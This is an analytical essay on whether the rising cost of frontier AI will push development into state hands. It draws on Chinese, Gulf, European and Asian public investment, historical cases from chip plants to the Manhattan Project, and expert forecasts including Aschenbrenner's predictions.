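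DeepSeek's October round is some of the best evidence so far that rising costs can bring in public money. The company doubled its fundraising target during the round, partly because the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen in four months from 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. But American export controls contributed to the high price, so security policy was part of the cause. DeepSeek might also have raised enough without state money, since Yicai Global reports overwhelming investor demand and nearly three quarters of the money came from outside the state.

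State ownership is harder to see at Moonshot. WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1% of its Beijing company to 18 government bodies, including the national pension fund. They invest through funds and partnerships, so none is on the direct share register. In May, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported that state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai had become Moonshot shareholders.

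Public money mattered a great deal to Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, while it was small. The company raised more than 16 billion yuan from state bodies and technology companies in about 15 rounds, according to DIGITIMES. Caixin Global (2025) lists investors linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu among its backers in March 2025. Telecom companies and other public-sector clients also supplied 43% of Z.ai's revenue from models installed on customers' own computers in the first nine months of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Since then, Z.ai has raised billions of dollars from a Hong Kong listing and a later share sale, and it is on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, Tom's Hardware reports.

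MiniMax has sought less government money. Alibaba owned 12.5% of the company after its listing, and MiniMax bought $54.9 million of services from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025, according to KrASIA's *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing*. MiniMax's revenue for all of 2025 was $79 million. Alibaba and ByteDance fund their own models mainly from their other businesses.

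As a group, leading Chinese developers get a substantial minority of their outside funding from the state, and most of the rest from technology companies, private funds and stock-market investors. But the Chinese state's influence over a company isn't always proportional to its investment. A state-backed fund has held 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary since 2021, and the stake came with a board seat.

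Chinese AI companies also have much less money than their American competitors. AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). China's AI industry therefore raised at most about 317 billion yuan ($47 billion) from public and private investors in those six months, less than the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May.

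### What money can't buy at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows why more public money might not close the gap quickly. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but by one estimate it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

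Researchers estimated Horinger's computing capacity from satellite images of the cooling equipment on its roofs. They calculated how much heat the equipment could remove, and from that how much computing equipment the buildings could power. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. The result was about 113,000 working Huawei chips, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

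Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which projects capacity equal to 141,000 H100s by early 2028. The Big Fund's third phase has enough capital to pay for seven sites the size of Horinger today, but finding chips for them would be much harder. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable production line is running at over 93% of capacity, that specialised memory is scarce, and that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips last year. Even if all those chips matched the Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, together they would have a little over half the computing power of Colossus 2.

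China has plenty of electricity and too many data centres. Wang reports that many have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Subsidising chip factories could eventually ease the chip shortage, but helping developers buy more computing now wouldn't.

### Gulf money at home and in American companies

The Gulf states have more money to invest relative to their size, and they can buy American chips if Washington agrees. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, although it isn't clear how much of that came from the state. Saudi Arabia has announced plans to invest more than $100 billion through its state AI company, Humain, which is aiming for 2.2 gigawatts of data centres.

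State funds from the region also own shares in American developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. MGX was also an original investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture.

These investments mean a foreign state pays for some frontier development, but they don't make the race state-backed. The companies still decide what to train, keep the finished models and compete with other companies. An investment would change who controls the models only if it gave a foreign government a say over training or a claim on the models. The US government has more power over these companies than their Gulf shareholders do. It can restrict who uses their models, as it did in June, and it decides whether Gulf data centres get advanced American chips. The UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return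 for closer ties with the American industry.

But an investor can gain influence without votes if a company expects to need more money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a July 2025 message obtained by Wired that the company wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf. He acknowledged that the prospect of more money in later rounds could still give those investors some soft power. OpenAI may be more exposed to such influence now, since investors from the UAE are helping to lead a funding round it has struggled to complete.

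Foreign state money could also delay the American government's involvement, because developers that raise money in Abu Dhabi or Doha need less from Washington. For the United States, Gulf funds therefore help keep the race commercial, much as private capital does.

### Europe, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea

The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, much of it from private investors. About €20 billion is for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 AI chips each. EU rules limit the Union's own contribution to 17% of a gigafactory's capital cost, and member states must at least match it. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski report at Colossus 2. Developers could train large models at these sites, but the programme funds infrastructure rather than a European frontier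 developer.

The United Kingdom allocated £2 billion to its AI plan in June 2025. This includes computing for researchers and up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies, but the plan doesn't fund a national frontier model.

India approved about $1.2 billion over five years in 2024, mainly to give its companies cheaper access to chips and to support local models. One beneficiary, Sarvam AI, trains models in Indian languages for uses such as health and education. A reported government stake in Sarvam would make the state a shareholder as well as a subsidizer, but Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's goal as making AI useful at home rather than matching the frontier.

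Japan's economy ministry budgeted about ¥387 billion ($2.5 billion) for domestic models, data and AI for robots in the 2026 financial year. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's aim as having a fallback in selected areas while staying part of global supply chains.

South Korea's ambitions come closest to the frontier. Its 2026 budget included about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI of all kinds. The government gives chips to selected companies and drops the weaker ones after each round of evaluation. It wants their models to reach 95% of the performance of the best foreign models.

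### Public spending and a single hyperscaler

The five hyperscalers will spend an average of about $155 billion each on capital investment in 2026. The table compares this with yearly public spending, spreading the sums for Humain, the Big Fund and the gigafactories evenly over five years. The Chinese rows overlap, and the figures for the UAE and the EU may include private money.

| Programme | Status of the money | Amount per year | Share of one hyperscaler's investment |
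|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, AI at home and abroad | Reportedly invested since early 2024 | $59 billion | 38% |
| China, all government AI investment | Bank forecast for 2025 | Up to $56 billion | 36% |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain | Announced | $20 billion | 13% |
| China, Big Fund's third phase | Committed | $9.5 billion | 6% |
| South Korea, all AI programmes | Budgeted for 2026 | $7 billion | 5% |
| EU, gigafactories | Announced | $5 billion | 3% |
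| China, state investment in DeepSeek | Raised in 2026 | $4.4 billion | 3% |
| Japan, domestic models, data and AI for robots | Budgeted for 2026 | $2.5 billion | 2% |
| United Kingdom, AI plan | Allocated over about four years | $0.7 billion | Under 1% |
| India, national AI programme | Approved over five years | $0.2 billion | Under 1% |

Very little of this money pays for training frontier models. The Big Fund finances chip factories, and most of the other programmes support data centres, research or a wide range of companies. Not all of the hyperscalers' spending goes to frontier training either, but they spend so much more that this doesn't change the comparison much.

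### Pooling the cost

Several countries together could afford more. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a joint project of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills and resources. The Oxford-led group argues that countries can save money by sharing the fixed cost of training, while each pays for its own use. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

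They project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They value existing and planned European computing at more than €20 billion. They think this is probably enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, although keeping up would take much more.

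Those figures now look too low. The $3 billion figure for the leading cluster of 2025 was less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for the hardware in xAI's Colossus that year. Research around the final training run would add much more to the cost. If a $6.6 billion run accounted for the same share of research compute as at MiniMax, the whole programme would cost $29 billion, or $69 billion at OpenAI's 2024 share.

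The group doesn't expect its members to match American spending. It recommends concentrating on promising research and reliable models, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier with less money. This strategy is still reasonable, but it has become more expensive. DeepSeek raised more than $23 billion within five months in 2026.

For a single mid-sized country, following is much cheaper than trying to lead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, which amounts to a 2.8-fold saving each year. Combined with the 49% yearly improvement in chips' performance per dollar, this gives:

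yearly fall in the cost of matching a model ≈ 2.8 × 1.49 ≈ 4.2-fold

If both trends continued, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $240 million to match in a year and $57 million in two. If frontier costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a new leading model would cost $3.5 billion next year and $12 billion the year after. A country can avoid even the cost of matching an older model by running an open-weight one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that secure national infrastructure for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

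Rising costs therefore give most governments a reason to buy access, adapt open models or share the cost rather than compete alone. But security concerns give them a reason to build their own models. After the June directive cut off access to two American models, France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on systems that might disappear overnight. Abecassis and colleagues add that frontier states may stop companies from releasing the most capable open-weight models, which would leave other countries further behind.

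A joint project would reduce this dependence but not end it, because European data centres still rely on imported AI chips. The US government could delay or stop the project by blocking exports of those chips.

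## What happened when other technologies outgrew private budgets?

Several earlier technologies became too expensive for most companies, and a few were too expensive for any company. If high costs tend to bring a technology under government control, we should see that in these cases.

| Technology | Companies left | Who paid | Who decided what to build | Did states compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
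| Leading-edge chip plants | Three | Chip buyers and investors, with subsidies | The companies | Yes, with subsidies and export controls |
| Large civil aircraft | Two main makers | Airlines and investors, with government loans | The companies, except for Concorde | Yes, over prestige and trade |
| The atomic bomb and the Moon landings | Contractors only | The state | The state | Yes, and the rivalry came first |
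| American railways | Hundreds, later a few | Investors, with public land and loans | The companies | Hardly |
| Superconducting Super Collider | Contractors only | The state, until 1993 | Congress | Hardly |

### Chip plants

The closest match to frontier AI is the manufacturing of the chips it runs on. A leading-edge chip plant cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s and $20 billion or more by the early 2020s. More than twenty companies ran such plants at the start of the century. By 2018 only three were still developing the most advanced processes: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The last to drop out was GlobalFoundries, which decided that the next generation cost too much even though it belonged to the state investment company of wealthy Abu Dhabi.

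The entry-cost model predicts this kind of decline in the number of firms, but with chips it took decades. Costs rose twentyfold over about 27 years, or roughly 12% a year, which was slow enough for sales to catch up. AI training costs growing 3.5-fold a year would rise twentyfold in less than two and a half years.

TSMC, the leading chipmaker, can still pay for its own plants. It spends about $40 billion a year on buildings and equipment, nearly all of it from earnings. Taiwan's government supplied almost half of the company's starting capital in 1987, but that was long before plants became this expensive.

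Governments intervened heavily in the chip industry again in the 2020s. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies, and Europe, Japan and South Korea expanded their own support. Congress was worried that most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In the same year, Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. By then, states were competing over where the plants were located and who could buy their products, even though TSMC could survive without their help.

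Intel was in more trouble, because it had fallen behind TSMC technically and its manufacturing business was losing billions of dollars a year. It first turned to private investors, selling 49% stakes in new plants in Ireland and Arizona to the investment firms Apollo and Brookfield. In August 2025, the US government became a shareholder.

### What Washington got for its Intel shares

Under the terms Intel announced, the government would receive 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. It would pay with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over: $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for making secure chips for the armed forces. The deal therefore gave Intel no new public money, though it did release the grants.

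The shares gave the government very little formal control. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. The deal even reduced its power by cancelling its rights to reclaim part of an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the profits.

One term does constrain Intel. If the company stops owning at least 51% of its manufacturing business within five years, the government can buy about 241 million more shares at $20 each. At the share price of $56.28 on 6 November 2026, that would be worth:

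241 million × ($56.28 − $20) ≈ $8.7 billion

Other shareholders would bear that cost. The government can't forbid Intel to sell its factories, but it has made the sale very expensive.

Its informal influence goes much further. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit over the deal. According to Intel's notes of a call in August 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer told the company's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but said that refusing would have consequences he couldn't predict. Earlier that month, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign over his ties to China. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reply that the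 board negotiated and won improvements, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

Officials then helped Intel find customers. eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says Trump and his Commerce Secretary urged Apple to have Intel make some of its chips while Apple was seeking a tariff exemption. The administration reportedly encouraged Nvidia and SpaceX to work with the company too, and Commerce officials followed Intel's technical progress closely. None of this depended on the votes attached to the shares, because a government that sets tariffs can put pressure on a company's customers without owning any of the company.

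The value of the government's Intel stake has swung widely. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) puts it at $36 billion in April. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts it at about $61 billion on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November, still 2.75 times the purchase price. Those totals count every share in the agreement, including 143 million that Intel reported were still in escrow in late June, to be released as the government pays for the secure chips. The other 290 million were worth about $16 billion at November's price.

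Intel's manufacturing business is recovering slowly. It lost $4.5 billion in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion a year earlier. Outside customers provided only $467 million of its $11.2 billion in revenue, although that was almost nine times the amount a year earlier. In April Intel spent $14.2 billion to buy back Apollo's share of the Irish plant. Public backing seems to have made Intel more attractive to customers and investors.

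Washington got far more control over General Motors, which was close to bankruptcy. During the financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into the company for about 60% of the shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Officials forced out the chief executive and appointed new directors. The government later sold its shares at a loss of roughly $10 billion. General Motors kept competing with other carmakers throughout.

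### Concorde, Airbus and a bankrupt engine maker

Aircraft development has also become far more expensive. Boeing spent about $1 billion developing the 747 in the late 1960s, and outside estimates for the 787, four decades later, are around $30 billion. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, which left Boeing and Airbus as the two main makers of large jets.

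Concorde shows what happened when governments made the decisions. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, under a treaty with no exit clause. The cost, first estimated at roughly £150 million, eventually passed £1 billion, and the two governments paid nearly all of it. Only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines. The Soviet Union built its own supersonic airliner, and President Kennedy started an American programme in 1963, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971. For a few years the three programmes were in a state-backed race, driven as much by prestige as by cost.

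European companies founded Airbus in 1970 with their governments' support, but it had to persuade ordinary airlines to buy its aircraft. Governments helped with loans called launch aid, which cover part of the cost of developing a new model and which Airbus repays as it sells the aircraft. Suppose a government lends $3.3 billion and Airbus agrees to repay $5.5 million for each of the first 600 aircraft (invented figures, ignoring interest). The government gets all its money back if Airbus sells 600, but less than $1.4 billion if Airbus sells only 250. Launch aid therefore moves some of the risk of failure to taxpayers, while Airbus still decides what to build and airlines decide whether to buy it.

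The United States complained that this was unfair, and Europe replied that Boeing benefited from military contracts, publicly funded research and tax breaks. A 1992 agreement limited launch aid to a third of development costs. In 2004 the United States withdrew from it, and both sides took their complaints to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against both. It allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and the European Union to put them on about $4 billion of American goods. The two sides agreed to a truce in 2021. The governments had supported rival manufacturers for decades, but their dispute was over market share, and the companies kept selling aircraft in each other's home markets.

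The aircraft industry also offers the best example of costs driving a company into state ownership. In February 1971 Rolls-Royce went bankrupt because a new engine for Lockheed's TriStar airliner had cost far more than planned. Britain's Conservative government had promised not to rescue failing companies, but it nationalised Rolls-Royce within weeks because the armed forces and many airlines depended on its engines. Lockheed, a major defence contractor, needed those engines too. Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to keep Lockheed in business, and the measure passed the Senate by a single vote.

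A frontier developer that the armed forces relied on might get similar treatment. But Lockheed repaid its loans, and Rolls-Royce kept competing with American companies for commercial engine sales under state ownership until the government sold it in 1987.

### The atomic bomb and the Moon landings

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme are the usual models for a government AI project. Their costs also rose quickly. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, reports that the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. Estimates for Apollo range from $19.4 billion to $25.8 billion. The lower figure is from NASA, cited by Stine, and the higher one, from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, includes buildings,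 salaries and overheads.

The government started both the Manhattan Project and the Moon program and was the only customer for each, so neither is a case of a technology outgrowing private budgets. Companies such as DuPont built and ran factories for the Manhattan Project, but the Army decided what they made and took all of it. Fear of a German bomb came before the spending. In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to the Moon. In both cases rivalry led states to pay, whereas the forecast is that the need for public money will lead to rivalry.

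Rivalry also loosened the usual limits on spending. Congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", while most members of Congress knew nothing about it. Dreier (2026) writes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win". Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and NASA requested no money for it in the 1974 budget because the programme had met its objectives.

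Stine compares both projects with federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. President Carter called the energy crisis the moral equivalent of war, but the threat was mostly economic, and private companies would have to sell the resulting technology. Funding peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the peak for each of the other two projects. One of the programmes, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, supported large projects that industry considered too risky to fund. The government closed it within a few years, in 1986, after oil prices had fallen.

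### After the railway and telecoms crashes

Private investors, many of them British, paid for most of America's nineteenth-century railways. The federal government gave the companies about 130 million acres of land and lent roughly $65 million to the first lines to the Pacific, partly to hold the country together during the Civil War. But the companies chose most of the routes and built far more track than traffic could support.

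In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it couldn't sell enough bonds for a new railway line, and dozens of railways defaulted. Another financial panic in 1893 put about a quarter of US track under court-appointed managers. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged the bankrupt lines and reduced their debts without a federal takeover, and the trains mostly kept running.

State control came later, for other reasons. Congress began regulating railway rates in 1887 because farmers and merchants complained about the companies' power. The government ran the whole network from the end of 1917 to 1920 to move troops and supplies, then gave it back. After the Penn Central railway went bankrupt in 1970, Congress created Amtrak to run passenger trains and Conrail to run freight in the Northeast, because so many businesses and commuters depended on them. The government sold Conrail to private investors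 in 1987.

The telecoms boom of the 1990s ended with even less of a rescue. American telecoms companies' yearly investment rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, but by 2002 they were using less than 3% of the fibre-optic lines. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and the US government bailed out neither. But when a Hong Kong company tried to buy a share of Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, American security officials objected and the company withdrew. A Singaporean state-owned firm bought control in 2003 after accepting security conditions. After an AI crash, officials could likewise spend no public money on a failed developer but still decide who may buy it.

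### A collider that Congress stopped funding

The Superconducting Super Collider was designed to smash protons together in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. It had no commercial use, so only governments would pay for it. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993, and the large foreign contributions that officials had counted on never arrived. Congress cancelled the project that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

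The United States could easily have afforded the project, which was costing about half a billion dollars a year, or less than 0.01% of GDP. But the Cold War was over, Congress wanted to cut the deficit, and no rival was about to build a similar machine that threatened the country. European governments built a smaller collider at CERN, near Geneva, by sharing the cost and reusing an existing tunnel, and the United States later contributed. States can respond to high costs by cooperating or giving up, as well as by racing.

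### How AI spending compares as a share of GDP

The fairest way to compare spending across such different periods is to divide the cost in the peak year by the size of the economy:

share of GDP = spending in the peak year ÷ GDP in that year

For AI in 2026, the hyperscalers' $777 billion of capital expenditure divided by a $33 trillion economy gives 2.4%.

| Project | Peak year | Yearly spending | GDP | Share |
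|---|---|---|---|---|
| American railways | About 1870 | $18 billion in 2025 dollars | $300 billion in 2025 dollars | 6% |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | 2026, so far | $777 billion | $33 trillion | 2.4% |
| Apollo | 1966 | $3 billion | About $800 billion | 0.4% |
| Manhattan Project | 1944 | About $0.9 billion | About $220 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's compute | 2026, so far | $50 billion | $33 trillion | 0.15% |
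| Super Collider | 1993 | About $0.5 billion | $6.9 trillion | 0.007% |

The yearly figure for the Manhattan Project is calculated from Stine's 0.4% of GDP. Stine dates the peak to 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944, which is more plausible because the project tested its bomb in July 1945. GDP was similar in both years, so the share barely changes. Apollo's share roughly doubles if it includes all of NASA's spending, which peaked at about 0.8% of GDP according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*.

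The railway figure is the least certain. It comes from an investor's estimate, Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, which also puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9%, more than twice Stine's share. A column in The Washington Times (2026) describes this year's AI investment as comparable to the railway boom of the 1850s. AI spending in 2026 is therefore probably somewhere between less than half the peak of one railway boom and level with the 1850s boom. The 2.4% is also a little too high, because it includes some spending abroad or unrelated to AI.

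Private companies are already investing about six times as much in AI, relative to the economy, as the US government spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. This comparison makes AI spending look larger because it sets a whole industry against single projects. OpenAI's compute spending is still a smaller share of GDP than the Manhattan Project's was, but it would pass that share in about 11 months if it kept growing threefold a year.

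Willison (2025) quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky's warning that AI data centres are short-lived and often need new equipment, whereas railway infrastructure could last a century. The companies that took over bankrupt railways got track they could use for decades. A government that rescued an AI developer would get chips that lose much of their value within a few years, and it would have to keep paying to stay at the frontier.

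### What the cases suggest about AI

Customer demand explains better than cost which projects governments took on. Investors paid for railways that took perhaps 6% of GDP, while the state paid for a bomb that took 0.4% and Congress refused to finish a collider that took a negligible share. Where enough people would pay for the product, companies kept control of development even at enormous cost, and governments contributed subsidies, loans or land. When governments went further, they usually feared a foreign rival or didn't want to lose a company that the country depended on.

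Frontier AI has plenty of paying customers, so on this evidence rising costs would probably leave it in private hands. But officials also fear that AI could decide a war, which makes it more like the atomic bomb than the railways. Financial losses and strategic importance can also combine to bring in the government, as they did at Intel and Rolls-Royce, where officials cared about the losses largely because of what the companies made.

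Five cases can't support much more than that. They are famous examples, and someone looking for state takeovers could have chosen canals, nuclear power or satellite launches instead. Technologies that companies abandoned because nobody would fund them are easy to overlook. The cases also aren't independent, because the Cold War shaped several of them and nearly all are American or European.

Chips, aircraft and railways are the three cases that began with a commercial market, and rising costs alone did not produce a lasting race between states in any of them. Three cases would prove little even if they were a random sample. If such a race followed half the time, there would still be about a 13% chance (0.5³) of seeing none in three cases. The count also depends on definitions, since anyone who regards launch aid as state backing could count aircraft as a case where rising costs did lead to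 such a race. Forecasters try to reduce these problems by counting larger groups of past projects, but the three cases here also differ from frontier AI in that their costs rose far more slowly.

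## What do forecasters and analysts expect?

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, combined a count of past projects with the judgment of eleven forecasters and policy experts. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build the first very advanced AI system. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, who wrote up the results in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, knew of no earlier structured forecast on the question.

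### A three-hour workshop

The forecast was about the first AI system that would let leading researchers improve AI algorithms ten times as fast. The organisers described a test in which one group of researchers works for ten weeks without modern AI, another works for one week with the new system, and judges compare the results without knowing which group produced them.

Participants had to assume that such a system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimate the chance that a government-led project would build it. A project counted as government-led if the government both controlled when development started and stopped and acquired the model.

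Six participants were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy, with experience in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and an Energy Department laboratory. Each participant made a forecast alone, then saw the others' forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms. They then looked at data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and made final forecasts, which didn't have to agree.

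The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also gave a range, on average 11% to 61%, that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. Discussion changed their forecasts little, since their first forecasts predicted their final ones very closely.

They also divided the 34% among five forms that a government-led project could take.

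| Form of project | How it would work | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system for the government | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| Nationalisation | A company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
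| Legal compulsion | The government uses the law to make one company build the system | 3% |

Four participants thought Washington wouldn't want to pick a winner and would rather draw on talent from several companies, which favours a consortium. Four also said government laboratories were far behind the industry, especially in talent.

The 4% chance of nationalisation covers only a takeover in the middle of the project. If the government bought a company before the project began, the result would count as a government laboratory. If it bought one after training ended, the project wouldn't count as government-led, though two participants thought a takeover was more likely then. The chance that Washington nationalises a developer at some point could therefore be well above 4%.

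### Counting past projects

The organisers gave participants data on 35 American innovations in five groups, each of which resembles advanced AI in some way. They calculated the share of projects in each group that met the definition of government-led.

| Group | Share led by the government | Resemblance to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | It may cost more than a single company can pay |
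| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is hard to build, and the payoff is uncertain |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | Companies and governments both want it |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It has uses across the economy, so companies can profit from it |
| Past AI developments | 23% | It belongs to a field that companies already lead |

A simple statistical model that weighted every group equally put the chance of a government-led project at 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data. But their final average was lower than the government-led share for every group except past AI developments.

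Some scepticism about the data was reasonable because each group contained so few innovations that reclassifying one could move a percentage by about ten points. The organisers also left out technologies developed in several countries, including electricity, railways and the car. Private inventors and companies did much of the work on all three, so the 40% for general-purpose technologies may be too high.

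The 78% figure for megaprojects is the workshop's best evidence that high costs lead to state involvement. But frontier AI already costs enough to count as a megaproject, and private investors are still paying for it. The threshold of 0.1% of US GDP is now about $33 billion, which is less than OpenAI's compute budget for this year.

### The reasons participants gave

Participants' most common reason to expect a government-led project was national security, particularly if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States. However, four thought officials would prefer to support private companies. Four thought the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Three expected the government to acquire a model only after a company had built it.

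Participants cited cost both for and against a government-led project. The argument against was that budgets are tight. The arguments for were that the government might spend even more than private industry after a major security shock, and that public funding could make a contract attractive to a company. No participant is recorded as arguing that private investors would run out of money, although three said the figure for megaprojects had influenced their forecasts.

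Private companies still decide when to train frontier models, so events up to December 2026 fit the participants' expectation that Washington would mostly play a supporting role. But they may have underestimated its willingness to compel companies. Three participants said the political climate didn't support legal compulsion and probably wouldn't change. In February 2026, the Pentagon reportedly threatened Anthropic with legal compulsion, though only to make it remove limits on an existing model, which wouldn't have counted as a government-led project.

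### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner is much more confident. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He expects it by 2027 or 2028. His argument has five steps:

1. AI will keep improving quickly as companies spend more on compute. By 2027 or 2028 it will automate much office work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, will follow soon afterwards.
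2. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology, and a lead of a few months could settle a war.
3. Start-ups can't protect it from Chinese spies or manage its dangers, and their chief executives shouldn't command such a weapon.
4. Officials will accept all this once most experts agree that AGI is near and a model does something frightening, such as hacking critical systems.
5. The government will then take charge, late and clumsily.

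Aschenbrenner doesn't think this requires outright nationalisation. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach nonetheless calls the plan the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, and contrasts it with Aschenbrenner's professed faith in the private sector.

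He also expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars. His precedent is the spring of 2020, when American politicians went from dismissing Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. If he is right about how governments behave in a crisis, ordinary budget limits are a poor guide to what Washington would spend on AI.

Cost plays a smaller part in his argument. In another chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he forecasts that a single training cluster will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and more than $1 trillion by 2030. He suggests that the trillion-dollar cluster might require a national consortium. But he thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, and that the supply of electricity, land and permits limits construction more than investors' willingness to pay does. By his figures, the government would take over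 while private money was still available.

His financial forecasts have held up well. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, and the annual rate is now approaching twice that. He also thought a company like Google or Microsoft might reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that rate by August. Investors have kept funding this growth, which counts against the idea that high costs alone lead to state backing.

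The frightening demonstration has arguably happened too. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The government restricted foreign access to the model in June, but hasn't merged the laboratories or moved their researchers to a secure site.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. The recommendation has not produced such a project. A year later, the US government compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project but left frontier models to companies. Aschenbrenner's deadline is more than a year away, so his forecast could still come true.

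Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. Fortune (2025) reports that he used the essays to launch a hedge fund that manages more than $1.5 billion. An investor in AI benefits when people believe spending will rise sharply, though it is less obvious that he would benefit from a government takeover.

### Why a new Manhattan Project isn't inevitable

Critics accept that armies will want AI but deny that governments must therefore run its development. Armies also need electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet no government set up a Manhattan Project to develop any of them. Governments buy all of these from private industry, often as a minor customer, and keep only the last stages of weapons production secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of the supply chain.

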